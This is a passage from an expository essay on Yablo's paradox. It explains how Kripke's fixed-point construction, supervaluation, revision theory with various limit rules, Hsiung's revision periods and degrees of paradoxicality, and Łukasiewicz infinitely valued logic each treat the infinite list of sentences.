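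To make this precise, we start with a language whose vocabulary already has a definite meaning, such as the language of arithmetic interpreted in the standard model, and add the predicate Tr. An interpretation of Tr consists of two sets with no members in common. The extension contains the sentences that Tr applies to, and the antiextension contains those it does not apply to. For any sentence in neither set, Tr is undefined. The logician Stephen Kleene's "strong" rules then give values to complex sentences:

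- "Not φ" is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and undefined if φ is undefined.
- "For every x, F(x)" is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one instance is false, and undefined otherwise.

By the second rule, "All of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is false if Nixon made at least one true assertion about Watergate, even if some of his other assertions have no truth value.

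The construction starts with an empty extension and an empty antiextension for Tr. At each step, we evaluate every sentence by these rules under the current interpretation of Tr, then put the true sentences into a new extension and the false ones into a new antiextension. The first evaluation settles the sentences that don't depend on Tr, such as "2 + 2 = 4". The second settles "'2 + 2 = 4' is true", the third settles the sentence that ascribes truth to that one, and so on.

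After all the finite stages, we combine their results and continue. This settles, for example, the statement that every sentence in the series just described is true. We number the stages with the ordinals, which continue beyond all the counting numbers.

The two sets never lose members, because under Kleene's rules, giving Tr a value where it had none can fill gaps elsewhere but never changes a value that a sentence already has. Since the language has a fixed stock of sentences, the sets must eventually stop growing. Re-evaluating every sentence then returns the same interpretation, so that interpretation is a fixed point. (It is an assignment of values, unlike the fixed points in Priest's argument about circularity, which were formulas.) The interpretation is called the least fixed point because every other fixed point agrees with all the values it assigns.

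In a fixed point, φ and Tr(φ) always have the same status, so Wintein (2011) describes them as interchangeable. But *Kripke's Theory*, an MIT teaching handout, notes that some instances of the T-schema are not true. For the liar L, "L is true if and only if L is not true" is undefined because both halves are undefined.

Kripke uses fixed points to define "grounded" and "paradoxical", which had been informal terms. A sentence is grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point, and its level is the first stage at which it gets one. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no value in any fixed point.

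### The Yablo list, stage by stage

At the first stage Tr is undefined for every sentence, so "Y_k is not true" is undefined for every k. Y_n generalises over the numbers k greater than n, so it is true only if all of its instances are true and false only if at least one is false. Since all of them are undefined, Y_n is undefined too, and Tr remains undefined for every Yablo sentence at the next stage. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, and pooling the results of earlier stages adds nothing, so the Yablo sentences have no value in the least fixed point.

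On a finite list of any length, the construction settles every sentence in two stages. The last sentence is true at the first stage, and all the others become false at the second, once Tr applies to the last.

Other fixed points give values to some ungrounded sentences, but none gives a value to any Yablo sentence. Suppose Y_n is true in some fixed point. Then every later sentence is false, including Y_(n+1). But if Y_(n+1) is false, some sentence after it is true, which contradicts the truth of Y_n. If Y_n is instead false, some later sentence is true, and the same argument applies to that sentence. So every Yablo sentence is paradoxical in Kripke's sense.

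This argument assumes that k ranges over the ordinary numbers. Schlenker makes the same restriction in *The Elimination of Self-Reference*, because all the sentences on the list can be false in a nonstandard model like Ketland's.

Schlenker also proves a more general result about lists in which each sentence states that a certain quantity of the later sentences are true, such as none, some, all or infinitely many, with the same quantity used throughout. In any fixed point, all the sentences on such a list have the same status. The status of each sentence depends only on how many later sentences are true, how many are false and how many are undefined, and at least one of these numbers is infinite. Suppose infinitely many sentences are false. The sentence just before any false one has the same counts as that one, except for one more false sentence, and adding one to infinity changes nothing.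 So it is false too, and so is every sentence before it. Since there are false sentences arbitrarily far along the list, every sentence is false. The same argument works for "true" and for "undefined".

This gives a quick test for paradox. We suppose that all the later sentences are true and work out the value of the sentence before them, then do the same supposing they are all false. The list is paradoxical if that sentence's value differs from theirs in both cases. The Yablo list is paradoxical because "no later sentence is true" is false if all later sentences are true, and true if they are all false. By the same test, the three variants that Karimi and Salehi turned into theorems of temporal logic are also paradoxical.

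### Chains that can be true or false

Suppose that each sentence P_n in an infinite list states only that P_(n+1) is true. This example, from Kripke, resembles the chain of agents more closely than the Yablo list does, since each member relies on the next. In the least fixed point, all these sentences are undefined, for the same reason as before. In any fixed point, P_n has the same status as P_(n+1), so the sentences are all true, all false, or all undefined, and each of these is possible.

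The truth-teller, a single sentence that reads "This sentence is true", behaves in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* contrasts the truth-teller, which can consistently be either true or false, with the liar, which can be neither. Like the truth-teller, the sentences P_n are ungrounded but not paradoxical. We could call them all true without contradiction, but nothing outside the chain would make them true.

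Schlenker proves that a consistent choice of values for the chain can't conflict with the rest of the language, as long as the chosen sentences depend on no sentences outside their own collection. We start the construction with the chosen values in place instead of with two empty sets. Re-evaluation preserves those values, and the construction then continues to a fixed point for the whole language.

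Schlenker's argument that all the sentences have the same status works only if they are arranged in a single line. If each sentence in an infinite family tree states that all its descendants are true, we can make one child of the root and all that child's descendants true, and every other sentence false. The root is then false because some of its descendants are false.

Mixing two paradoxical lists can also remove the paradox. Oxford University Press' *Mixed Yablo Paradoxes* considers lists in which some sentences state that all later ones are false, as in Yablo's list, and others that at least one later sentence is false, as in Sorensen's queue. If both kinds occur infinitely often, we can consistently make every "at least one" sentence true and every "all" sentence false, because each sentence then has both true and false sentences after it. If either kind occurs only finitely often, the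 paradox remains. Only countably many of these lists are paradoxical, and uncountably many are not, so most are consistent. The consistent lists are still ungrounded, because every sentence on them is about later sentences on the same list.

### Saying that the sentences are not true

Viewed from outside the language, no sentence on the Yablo list is true in the least fixed point. Kripke admits that we cannot truly state such facts in the language itself, because "φ is not true" is undefined whenever φ is. For example, "No sentence after Y_0 is true" accurately describes the fixed point, but this sentence is Y_0, which has no value.

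Kripke's remedy is to "close off" the fixed point by moving every sentence outside the extension of Tr into the antiextension. Tr is then defined for every sentence, and the language has only two values. Since no Yablo sentence is in the extension, "Y_k is not true" holds for every k, so every Y_n holds although Tr applies to none of them. The liar also holds without being in the extension. The T-schema is guaranteed only for sentences that had a value before the closing off, and it fails for every Yablo sentence.

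Ketland's model keeps the T-schema for each sentence on the list but adds unreachable numbers, whereas the closed-off model keeps the ordinary numbers but gives up the T-schema for every sentence on the list. After closing off, Tr still applies to the sentences that were true in the fixed point, but it no longer expresses truth in the closed-off language, because Y_0 now holds and Tr does not apply to it. To describe truth in that language, we need a new predicate in a further language. Kripke concedes that this brings back something of Tarski's hierarchy.

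### Other ways to treat the gaps

The construction works with any evaluation rules under which filling a gap never reverses an existing value. One alternative to Kleene's rules is Bas van Fraassen's supervaluation, in which we consider every admissible way of filling all the gaps in a partial interpretation of Tr. A sentence is true if it holds under all these completions, false if it fails under all of them, and undefined otherwise.

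Supervaluation preserves more of ordinary logic than Kleene's rules do. For example, "if Y_0, then Y_1" ought to be true, because if no sentence after Y_0 is true, then no sentence after Y_1 is true. The conditional is undefined under Kleene's rules, because Y_0 and Y_1 are both undefined, but true under supervaluation, because it holds in every completion.

But the Yablo sentences still get no value. If we admit all completions, at each stage of the construction there is one completion where the extension of Tr contains no Yablo sentence, so every Y_n holds, and another where it contains all of them, so every Y_n fails.

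No other fixed point under this scheme gives them values either. If Y_n were true, every later Yablo sentence would have to be in the antiextension, and so be false, since otherwise some completion would add one of them to the extension. But then Y_(n+1) would hold under every completion, so it would be both true and false. If Y_n were false, it would fail under every completion, including the one that adds nothing to the extension. Some later Yablo sentence would therefore already be true in the fixed point, which we have just shown to be impossible.

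Kripke also considers admitting only completions whose extension is a consistent set of sentences to which no other sentence can be added without contradiction. "Every sentence or its negation is true" is then true in the least fixed point, even though paradoxical sentences such as Y_0 still have no value. This is possible because, under supervaluation, an "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is.

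A paraconsistent theory allows the extension and the antiextension to overlap, so a sentence can be both true and false. Suppose every Yablo sentence is both. Then "Y_k is not true" is also both true and false for every k. Each Y_n is true because all its instances are true, and false because at least one of them is false. Re-evaluating the sentences therefore gives the same values, so this assignment is an inconsistent fixed point.

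If we allow overlaps but no gaps, every sentence in the list must be both true and false. A sentence that was only true would need every later sentence to be only false, and a sentence that was only false would need a later one that was only true. The rest of the argument is the same as before, with "both" in place of "neither". This reading requires a weaker logic, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything.

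### Is this only luck?

Yablo came to think that a theory of truth could give the list acceptable values and still explain it wrongly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw the list as a challenge to any account that attributes paradox to circularity, even if the account's formal machinery handles the list by "logical luck". The encyclopedia adds that Kripke's account is arguably one of these. Yablo says that circularity has been the universal explanation of paradox since Bertrand Russell. If that explanation is wrong, there is no reason to expect a theory built on it to give the right result for a list without circles.

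Kripke's theory requires groundedness, which is not the same as the absence of circles. When we trace what a sentence's truth depends on, looking for sentences that don't mention truth, the search can fail by returning to its starting point or by never ending. Kripke's first examples of ungroundedness include the chain of sentences P_n, which contains no circle. Yablo himself required truth to be grounded in *Truth and reflection* (1985): whatever makes a sentence true must ultimately lead back to facts that do not involve truth.

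This reply seems right about why the list has no value in the least fixed point, but it doesn't explain why the list is paradoxical, because the harmless chain of sentences P_n is just as ungrounded. Kripke's definition of "paradoxical" classifies the two differently but doesn't explain why they differ. Schlenker's theorem comes closer to an explanation, also without mentioning circles. All the sentences on the list must have the same status, and a Yablo sentence reverses any truth value that the later ones share.

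### Languages that descend forever

Tarski's hierarchy of languages ensures groundedness by starting from a language without a truth predicate. Kripke shows that the least fixed point contains all the finite levels of this hierarchy. We can define "true at level 1" as "true, and free of the word 'true'", "true at level 2" as "true, and using no notion of truth except truth at level 1", and so on. For any sentence, each of these predicates either applies or does not.

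Visser's paradox arises when the levels of truth predicates go down without end. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, describe it as Yablo's list with a different truth predicate at each level. In one version, the sentence S_n is "for every k greater than n, S_k is not true_k". The predicate true_k applies only to sentences whose truth predicates all have indices greater than k, so no sentence can apply a truth predicate to itself and the liar cannot arise.

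Yablo's argument still works if we replace "S_n is true" with "S_n is true_n" throughout. It shows that no S_n is true_n, and then that S_0 is true_0 after all.

Halbach and Rossi derive an outright contradiction because their version of the T-schema generalises over the indices. They note that some other versions are only ω-inconsistent. As with the original list, this is because a separate principle for each level doesn't justify a conclusion about all levels at once.

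Visser's result does not rule out every descending hierarchy. Kripke returned to his 1975 remark about descending languages in a 2019 paper, *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages*. He had relied on a 1968 paper by Joseph Harrison about pseudo-well-orderings, and his descending hierarchy is a standard model. Several writers had assumed that he was relying on the compactness theorem, which would yield a nonstandard model. Halbach and Rossi report that, by Kripke's later account, the 1975 remark was not about the Yablo–Visser paradox. But he says that Yablo's paradox later proved to be a key to interpreting his result.

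A well-ordering is an ordering with no endless descent. Harrison's pseudo-well-orderings have endless descents, but none of these is hyperarithmetical. The hyperarithmetical sequences include every sequence definable in arithmetic and many more complex ones. This suggests how Kripke's hierarchy can avoid contradiction. Visser's list could be written in the languages along a descent only if those languages had a formula that picks out the descending sequence of levels. With such a formula, Yablo's argument would refute the hierarchy, so the languages can't have one.

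Even a consistent hierarchy of this kind does not give us a way to work out which sentences are true, because truth in each language depends on truth in the next and there is no language to start from. If there were a bottom level, we could start there and work upwards. Kripke's least fixed point also lets us work upwards from a starting point, but without separate languages. Each grounded sentence gets its value from sentences settled at earlier stages. The stages are numbered by ordinals, so any path back through them ends after finitely many steps.

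## What happens when the Yablo sentences are revised again and again?

In Kripke's construction, a sentence keeps any value it gets, and the Yablo sentences never get one. The revision theory of truth gives every sentence a value from the start and lets the values change. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed it independently in 1982, and Gupta later extended it with Nuel Belnap. Under this theory, the Yablo sentences end up alternating forever between all true and all untrue, just as the liar alternates between true and untrue.

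### Guess, evaluate, guess again

A guess is a set of sentences that we provisionally take to be true. Given a guess, Tr applies to exactly the sentences in the set, so ordinary two-valued logic makes every sentence of the language either true or false. The sentences that come out true form the next guess, and repeating this gives a revision sequence. For example, let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". If a guess leaves out L, then L comes out true, so the next guess contains it and the one after that leaves it out again.

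Other sentences settle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this trio:

- A: "B is true or C is true."
- B: "A is true."
- C: "A is not true."

Whatever we guess at first, exactly one of B and C is true at stage 1, so A is true at stage 2. From stage 3 onwards, A and B are true and C is untrue. This agrees with informal reasoning, whereas Kripke's least fixed point under Kleene's rules leaves all three undefined.

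A sentence is stable in a revision sequence if its value never changes after some stage, and unstable otherwise. A sentence is categorical if it is stably true in every revision sequence or stably false in every one. A, B and C are categorical. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is stable in every sequence but not categorical, because it keeps whatever value we first guess.

The founders proposed this procedure for different reasons. According to Lin (2020), in *Comparing Fixed-Point and Revision Theories of Truth from the Perspective of Paradoxicality*, Herzberger wanted a version of Kripke's construction that works with classical logic, since classical reasoning produces the paradoxes. Gupta thought that learning the word "true" means learning a rule for improving a guess about which sentences are true. He and Belnap later treated the T-schema as a circular definition of truth.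 On this view, "L is true if and only if L is not true" is a rule for getting from one guess to the next. It does not require both sides to have the same value under a single guess, so no contradiction follows.

### The list worked in full

To revise the Yablo list, we only need to know which Yablo sentences the current guess contains. Y_n comes out true exactly when the guess contains no Y_k with k greater than n. There are three cases:

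- If the guess contains no Yablo sentence, all of them come out true.
- If it contains infinitely many, every Y_n has one of these after it, so all of them come out untrue.
- If it contains finitely many, and m is the highest index among them, Y_n comes out true exactly when n is at least m.

In the last case the next guess contains infinitely many Yablo sentences, namely Y_m and all those after it, so at the following stage they are all untrue. After that they are all true, then all untrue, and so on. If we start by guessing that only Y_5 is true, we get:

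| Stage | Y_0 to Y_4 | Y_5 | Y_6 and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | untrue | true | untrue |
| 1 | untrue | true | true |
| 2 | untrue | untrue | untrue |
| 3 | true | true | true |
| 4 | untrue | untrue | untrue |
| 5 | true | true | true |

Every starting guess leads to this two-step cycle by stage 2 at the latest.

A finite list, by contrast, settles within two stages whatever truth values we guess at the start, so each of its sentences is categorical. It also settles within two stages in Kripke's construction.

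In the chain where each P_n states that P_(n+1) is true, each revision moves the whole pattern of values one place towards the start. If we guess that only P_5 is true, then only P_4 is true at the next stage, then only P_3, and after stage 5 none is. If we guess that they are all true, they stay true, and if we guess that only the even-numbered ones are true, the values alternate forever. So the result depends entirely on the starting guess, whereas on the Yablo list the starting guess affects only the first few stages and whether "all true" falls on odd or even stages.

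### Limit stages

As in Kripke's construction, some sentences don't settle at any finite stage, so we continue to a stage ω after all the finite ones, then to ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

A limit stage such as ω has no stage immediately before it, so we need a separate rule for choosing the guess there. Everyone agrees that a sentence whose value has stabilised before the limit keeps that value. The rules differ on the unstable sentences:

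- Herzberger makes them all untrue.
- Gupta's 1982 rule returns them to their values in the starting guess.
- Belnap's rule, which he and Gupta later adopted, allows any choice, so one starting guess can lead to many revision sequences.

As Lin reports, one of Gupta's reasons for rejecting Herzberger's rule was that it misclassified some sentences that Gupta considered paradoxical.

Suppose we start from the guess in the table. Each Yablo sentence keeps changing through the finite stages, so they are all unstable at ω. Under Herzberger's rule, they are all untrue at ω and all true at ω + 1. Under Gupta's rule, only Y_5 is true at ω, and the stages in the table repeat. Under Belnap's rule, we could make only the prime-numbered sentences true at ω, and then none would be true at ω + 1.

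No limit rule can make the list stable. A limit rule only supplies a guess, and after any guess the list enters its two-step cycle within two stages. It then alternates through infinitely many stages before the next limit. This argument also covers later rules, such as Aladdin Yaqūb's, which makes the guess at one limit depend on the guesses at others.

Gupta and Belnap also define a weaker condition, near stability, which allows a sentence to fluctuate after each limit as long as it settles within finitely many stages. The Yablo sentences fail this condition too.

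For other sentences the limit rule does matter. Löwe's *Revision Forever!* discusses a pair in which the first sentence states that at least one of the two is false and the second states that both are. Intuitively, the first is true and the second false, and revision leaves this guess unchanged. But if we guess that both are true, revision makes both false, then both true again. Herzberger's and Gupta's rules keep this sequence alternating forever. Belnap's rule allows us to choose the unchanging guess at a limit, after which the pair is stable, but doesn't require it. Gupta and Belnap ensure that this guess is eventually chosen by considering only "fully varied" sequences, in which every guess that the limit rule permits eventually occurs. The Yablo list can't be stabilized this way because revision changes every guess about it.

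The rules also give different results for how the Yablo sentences are related. Under Herzberger's rule, "Y_0 if and only if Y_5" is stably true, because all the Yablo sentences change together from the first limit on. Under Gupta's rule, starting from the guess that only Y_5 is true, the biconditional is nearly stable but not stable. It fails at one stage after every limit, because that guess returns and makes Y_0 untrue and Y_5 true. Another of Gupta and Belnap's theories allows only guesses that are consistent and contain each sentence or its negation. At a limit, such a guess can't contain both Y_5 and the biconditional while leaving out Y_0, so the biconditional is stable again.

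Löwe finds this variety of systems worrying, since an account of something as basic as truth shouldn't depend on such details. He proposes treating the revision patterns themselves as the analysis, without reducing them to a verdict on each sentence. If we had to give a verdict, the liar and the truth-teller would both be "undefined", but their patterns show that the liar has no stable value and the truth-teller has two. This proposal suits the Yablo list because its pattern within each run of finite stages is the same under every limit rule.

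### Revision periods

We can compare paradoxes by how long their patterns take to repeat. Hsiung (2022), in *Some Open Questions about Degrees of Paradoxes*, considers revision sequences with finite stages only. A number m is a period of a collection of sentences if some revision sequence has a stage from which the values of all the sentences repeat every m stages. The same starting stage must work for every sentence in the collection. A period is primary if no other period of the collection divides it.

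A paradoxical collection never has period 1, because then revision would leave some guess about it unchanged. The liar has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, of which only 2 is primary. The Yablo list has the same periods, as the three cases above show.

Other paradoxes have other periods. In Jourdain's card paradox, the front of a card reads "The sentence on the back is not true" and the back reads "The sentence on the front is true". If we guess that both are untrue, the front becomes true, then the back does too, then the front becomes untrue, and then the back does, which takes four stages. A paradox by Lan Wen has the primary period 3. It consists of three sentences:

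- A: "B is true and C is not."
- B: "A is not true or C is true."
- C: "A and B are both true."

If we start by guessing that only B is true, the first revision makes only A and B true, the second makes only A and C true, and the third makes only B true again. Every other starting guess leads into this cycle.

In *Boolean Paradoxes and Revision Periods*, Hsiung (2017) shows that for any finite collection of numbers greater than 1, none of which divides another, some paradox has exactly those numbers as its primary periods. For example, one can construct a paradox with the primary periods 2 and 3. Hsiung notes that every paradox previously known in the literature has at most one primary period.

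### Degrees of paradoxicality

The periods are connected with Hsiung's evaluation points. A sentence can have different values at different points, so each point has its own guess. If an arrow leads from u to v, the guess at v must be the result of revising the guess at u. A collection of sentences is paradoxical on a graph of points and arrows if no choice of guesses meets this condition for every arrow. A revision sequence is the case where the points form a line, 0 → 1 → 2 and so on. Paradox in the ordinary sense is the case of one point with an arrow to itself, where revision would have to leave the guess unchanged.

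One paradox has at most the degree of another if the second is paradoxical on every graph where the first is. Two paradoxes have the same degree if they are paradoxical on exactly the same graphs. The liar is harmless on a ring of two points but paradoxical on a ring of three. Wen's paradox has period 3, so it is paradoxical on the ring of two and harmless on the ring of three, which makes its degree incomparable with the liar's. Jourdain's card is paradoxical on both rings and has a higher degree than the liar.

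Boolean paradoxes are finite paradoxical collections of sentences built only from "not", "and", "or" and claims that particular sentences are true. Their periods determine their degree. The total of a walk on a graph is the number of arrows it follows forwards minus the number it follows backwards. *Boolean Paradoxes and Revision Periods* proves that a Boolean paradox is paradoxical on a graph if and only if some walk that returns to its starting point has a nonzero total that is not one of the paradox's periods. It follows that if one Boolean paradox has a lower degree than another, a third has a degree between theirs.

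This theorem does not apply to the Yablo list, which is not Boolean because each of its sentences generalises over infinitely many others. Hsiung (2013), in *Equiparadoxicality of Yablo's Paradox and the Liar*, gives a separate proof that the list and the liar are paradoxical on exactly the same graphs, namely those that contain a cycle with an odd number of steps, where each step may follow an arrow in either direction.

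The first part follows from the three cases of revision. If a guess contains infinitely many Yablo sentences, the next one contains none. If it contains finitely many or none, the next one contains infinitely many. So "the guess contains infinitely many Yablo sentences" switches between true and false at every arrow, just as the liar does. If some choice of guesses for the list obeys all the arrows, we can therefore obey them for the liar too, by making it true at exactly the points whose guess contains infinitely many Yablo sentences. Conversely, if we have acceptable values for the liar, we can make every Yablo sentence true where the liar is true and none true where it isn't.

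The condition about odd cycles comes from the fact that the liar must have opposite values at the two ends of every arrow. This means colouring the points with two colours so that connected points differ, which is possible exactly when there is no odd cycle.

### Paradoxes with no period

The ω-cycle liar has no period at all. It consists of an infinite series Q_0, Q_1, Q_2 and so on, plus one further sentence, Q_ω:

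- Q_0: "Q_ω is not true."
- Q_(k+1): "Q_k is true", for each k.
- Q_ω: "Every Q_k is true."

If we first guess that none of these sentences is true, Q_0 becomes true at stage 1, Q_1 at stage 2, and so on. At every finite stage most of the series is still untrue, so Q_ω stays untrue. Through the finite stages, each sentence changes at most once, but some sentence changes at every stage, so the collection never begins to repeat. The whole series is true at stage ω, so Q_ω then becomes true and makes Q_0 untrue again, which means the full circuit takes infinitely many steps.

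This paradox can also arise without a cycle among the evaluation points. Hsiung's example is a line of points with no beginning, … → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0. There Q_k is true at a point exactly when Q_0 was true k steps earlier, that is, when Q_ω was untrue k + 1 steps earlier. So Q_ω is true at a point exactly when it is untrue at every point two or more steps earlier. This is nearly the Yablo list, with earlier points in place of later sentences, and Yablo's argument again yields a contradiction. The Yablo list itself is not paradoxical on this line, because it can alternate between all true and all untrue.

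On a line with a first point, nothing is paradoxical, because we can guess anything at that point and revise from there. More generally, *Tarski's theorem and liar-like paradoxes* (2014) shows that the ω-cycle liar is paradoxical exactly on the graphs where some walk goes arbitrarily far back against the arrows, with each step forward cancelling a step back. These graphs include rings, since one can walk backwards round them forever. On all other graphs, we can assign each point a stage of an ordinary revision sequence, which gives acceptable guesses for the whole language. The ω-cycle liar therefore has the highest possible degree.

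A paradox by Vann McGee also has this highest degree. Its first sentence, M_0, is "Some sentence in this series is not true", and each later M_(k+1) states that M_k is true. On the line with no beginning, M_0 is true at a point exactly when it is untrue at some earlier point, which is the pattern of Sorensen's queue. So the ω-cycle liar and McGee's paradox both contain sentences that refer back to themselves, but their contradictions don't require the evaluation points to form a cycle. The Yablo list contains no such sentences, but its contradiction does require a cycle of evaluation points.

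### Does unwinding preserve the degree?

Cook's unwinding procedure turns a paradox into an infinite one of Yablo's kind. We replace each sentence with copies numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and make each copy refer to all higher-numbered copies of the sentence the original referred to. Unwinding the liar gives the Yablo list. Unwinding Jourdain's card gives two infinite rows, where each sentence in the first row states that all higher-numbered sentences in the second are untrue, and each sentence in the second states that all higher-numbered sentences in the first are true. If we start by supposing that no sentence is true and revise repeatedly, all the sentences in a row have the same truth value as the corresponding side of the card at each stage, and the pattern repeats every four stages.

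Hsiung reports that unwinding preserves the degree of every liar cycle of finite length, including the card, and conjectures that it does so for all paradoxes. The 2022 survey still lists this conjecture as open. The method used for the liar might extend to paradoxes in which each sentence depends on only finitely many others, because these are paradoxical on a graph only if they are paradoxical on some finite part of it. The ω-cycle liar, however, is paradoxical on the line with no beginning but not on any finite part of that line, since every finite part has a first point. Hsiung therefore expects the ω-cycle liar and McGee's paradox to be the difficult cases.

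*Unwinding Modal Paradoxes on Digraphs* (2020) proves a related theorem for Boolean collections whose sentences can also state that others are necessary, meaning true at every point that an arrow from the current point leads to. If a graph is definable in the language, such a collection is paradoxical on it if and only if the collection's unwinding on that graph is paradoxical. The theorem determines when the unwound sentences are paradoxical in the ordinary sense. The conjecture requires more, because it compares the graphs on which the original and the unwound version are paradoxical.

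If the conjecture is true, unwinding the ω-cycle liar would produce a paradox that has no self-reference among its sentences and doesn't need a cycle among the evaluation points. None of the paradoxes discussed so far has both features.

### One sentence and infinitely many

*Equiparadoxicality of Yablo's Paradox and the Liar* presents the theorem as compatible with Yablo's claim to have avoided self-reference. On this reading, Yablo removed self-reference from a paradox without changing the kind of cycle it needs among the evaluation points. That seems right, but periods and degrees record only how values change under revision. They don't record how many sentences are involved or what each one depends on, and the list and the liar differ greatly in both respects.

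The liar is one sentence that depends only on itself. Hsiung proves in *Reference Digraphs of Non-Self-Referential Paradoxes* (2024) that every paradox without self-reference contains infinitely many sentences that each depend on infinitely many others. Infinitely many of these lie along a single endless path of dependence, as in the Yablo list. Timo Beringer and Thomas Schindler conjectured that the Yablo pattern underlies every such paradox in a precise graph-theoretic sense, but this is still unproved.

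In any finite version of the list, the truth values eventually settle, so the period is 1. Period 2 appears only when the list has no end, so no finite group of its sentences can account for it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the revision theory, like Kripke's, arguably explains paradox by circularity. Gupta and Belnap have a reply that Kripke does not, because the circularity in their theory belongs to the definition of truth and not to particular sentences. To work out whether Y_0 is true, we already need a guess about what is true, even though Y_0 never mentions itself. But this also holds for the harmless chain of sentences P_n, so a circular definition of truth can't be the whole explanation of the paradox. The Yablo list differs from that chain in that revision eventually reverses every guess about it.

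## What happens when truth is replaced by degrees or probabilities?

In a guess about the Yablo list, a sentence can only be true or untrue, and revision reverses every such guess. If sentences can instead have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), reversal leaves only one half unchanged, because the negation of a sentence with value one half also has value one half. These values can be degrees of truth, as when "That box is small" is partly true of a medium-sized box, or probabilities, as when a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads.

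Degrees of truth and probabilities follow different rules. In the logic described next, an "or" statement is exactly as true as the truer of its parts. If "The coin lands heads" were half true, "The coin lands heads or it doesn't" would also be half true, even though its probability is 1.

### The list in Łukasiewicz logic

Jan Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic treats every real number from 0 to 1 as a degree of truth. Its rules, with one added for truth, are:

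- "Not φ" has the value 1 minus the value of φ.
- "If φ, then ψ" has the value 1 if ψ is at least as true as φ. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by the difference between them.
- "For every x, F(x)" has the greatest lower bound of the values of its instances, which is the largest number that none of them falls below.
- Tr(φ) has the same value as φ.

Every instance of the T-schema is therefore fully true, even for the liar, whose instance is undefined under Kleene's rules.

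Let v_n be the value of Y_n. "Y_k is not true" has the value 1 − v_k, and v_n is the greatest lower bound of these values for all k greater than n. This gives

v_n = 1 − (the least upper bound of v_(n+1), v_(n+2), v_(n+3), …).

Setting every v_n to one half satisfies this equation, and nothing else does:

1. As n increases, fewer sentences come after Y_n, so the least upper bound of the later values falls or stays the same. Therefore v_n rises or stays the same.
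2. If the values never fall, leaving out some sentences at the start doesn't change the least upper bound of the rest. It is the same number, s, for every n.
3. So v_n = 1 − s for every n, and all the sentences have the same value.
4. The least upper bound of values that all equal 1 − s is 1 − s. So s = 1 − s, which makes both s and v_n equal to one half.

A comment on *Infinitesimally False*, an essay about this logic, gives the same solution. A similar argument gives every sentence in Sorensen's queue, where each states that some later one is untrue, a value of one half. In the non-paradoxical chain where P_n states that P_(n+1) is true, all the sentences must have the same value, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The sentences in a finite Yablo list keep their ordinary truth values.

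Yablo's argument fails in Łukasiewicz logic because it uses the supposition "Y_n is true" twice, first to infer that Y_(n+1) is untrue, and then to infer that every sentence after Y_(n+1) is untrue, which would make Y_(n+1) true. Classical logic allows this because it includes contraction, the principle that two uses of a supposition can be replaced with one. Łukasiewicz logic lacks contraction. For example, if φ is half true, then "if φ, then if φ, then 0 = 1" is fully true, but "if φ, then 0 = 1" is only half true.

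Three values (0, one half and 1) would be enough for the liar and the Yablo list, but not for every sentence. Let E be "It is not the case that if E is untrue, then E is true". If E has the value e, the conditional inside it has the value 2e, or 1 if 2e is greater than 1. E negates that conditional, so e must equal 1 minus the conditional's value, and the only solution is e = 1/3. *Infinitesimally False* explains that any finite collection of such sentences has a solution, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies because the rules for "not", "if", "and" and "or" are continuous, which means that a small change in the values of the parts never makes the value of the whole jump.

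### A sentence with no degree of truth

This guarantee does not extend to sentences that generalise over all numbers. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that Peano arithmetic in this logic is classical PA, but that adding a truth predicate with the full T-schema makes it ω-inconsistent. The ω-inconsistency comes from a sentence outside the Yablo list, since the list has a solution on the ordinary numbers.

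Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, gives a version of that sentence. Let G be "Some D_n is true", where the sentences D_n are:

- D_1: "If G is true, then 0 = 1."
- D_(n+1): "If G is true, then D_n is true", for each n from 1 upwards.

No degree of truth works for G. If G has the value g, then D_1 has the value 1 − g, and each further "if G is true" adds another 1 − g until the total reaches 1. If g is less than 1, however close, some D_n therefore has the value 1, and then G has the value 1. If g equals 1, every D_n has the value 0, and so does G.

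In effect, G states that it is less than fully true. No single sentence built from the continuous connectives can express this, because the value of "less than fully true" jumps from 1 to 0 when the value of the sentence it describes reaches 1. The sentences D_n approximate this jump increasingly closely, and the word "some" combines them all.

Bacon also shows how the theory proves G. By the definition of G, if G is true, then some D_n is true. In Łukasiewicz logic, we can move "some" to the front, so for some n, if G is true, then D_n is true. But "if G is true, then D_n is true" is D_(n+1), so some D_(n+1) is true, which is what G states. Once we have G, we can refute each D_n, because G and D_n together give "0 = 1" after n steps. The theory therefore proves that some D_n is true and refutes every one of them.

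Bacon questions the step that moves "some" to the front. He identifies two weaker logics that do not allow it, but leaves open whether either can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

For each particular sentence φ, the theory proves that "not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true. Barrio and Da Re report a result of Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson that adding the single statement that this holds for every sentence φ makes the theory inconsistent.

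In *Truth as a logical connective*, Yatabe (2015) counts Yablo's paradox among the causes of ω-inconsistency. He had earlier traced the problem to co-induction. An inductive definition builds up from a first case, as when we count from 0. A co-inductive definition has no starting case. It gives the first item of an endless sequence and applies the same definition to the rest. Computer scientists use such definitions for processes that never stop. Yatabe argued that a truth predicate lets us define sentences in this way, and that rejecting ω-inconsistent theories would mean giving up a useful tool.

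Barrio and Da Re reply with a sentence A that states that A is true, that "A is true" is true, and so on forever. This sentence also has a co-inductive definition, but we can add it to PA and keep the ordinary numbers. The Yablo list in Łukasiewicz logic supports their reply, because each of its sentences refers to later ones without end, yet they can all have the truth value one half.

*Infinitesimally False* proposes keeping degrees of truth but adding values infinitesimally close to 1. "Every number" then means every number up to N, where N is an unreachable nonstandard number. G can have the value N/(N + 1), because D_N then has the same value and no other D_n has a higher one. The essay notes that such a theory may contain fewer numbers than PA or express truth only for smaller theories of the same kind.

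This remedy would also undo the solution for the Yablo list. Y_N would have no sentence after it, so it would be true and all the others false. The same pattern occurs in Ketland's nonstandard model, where one unreachable number satisfies Y(x).

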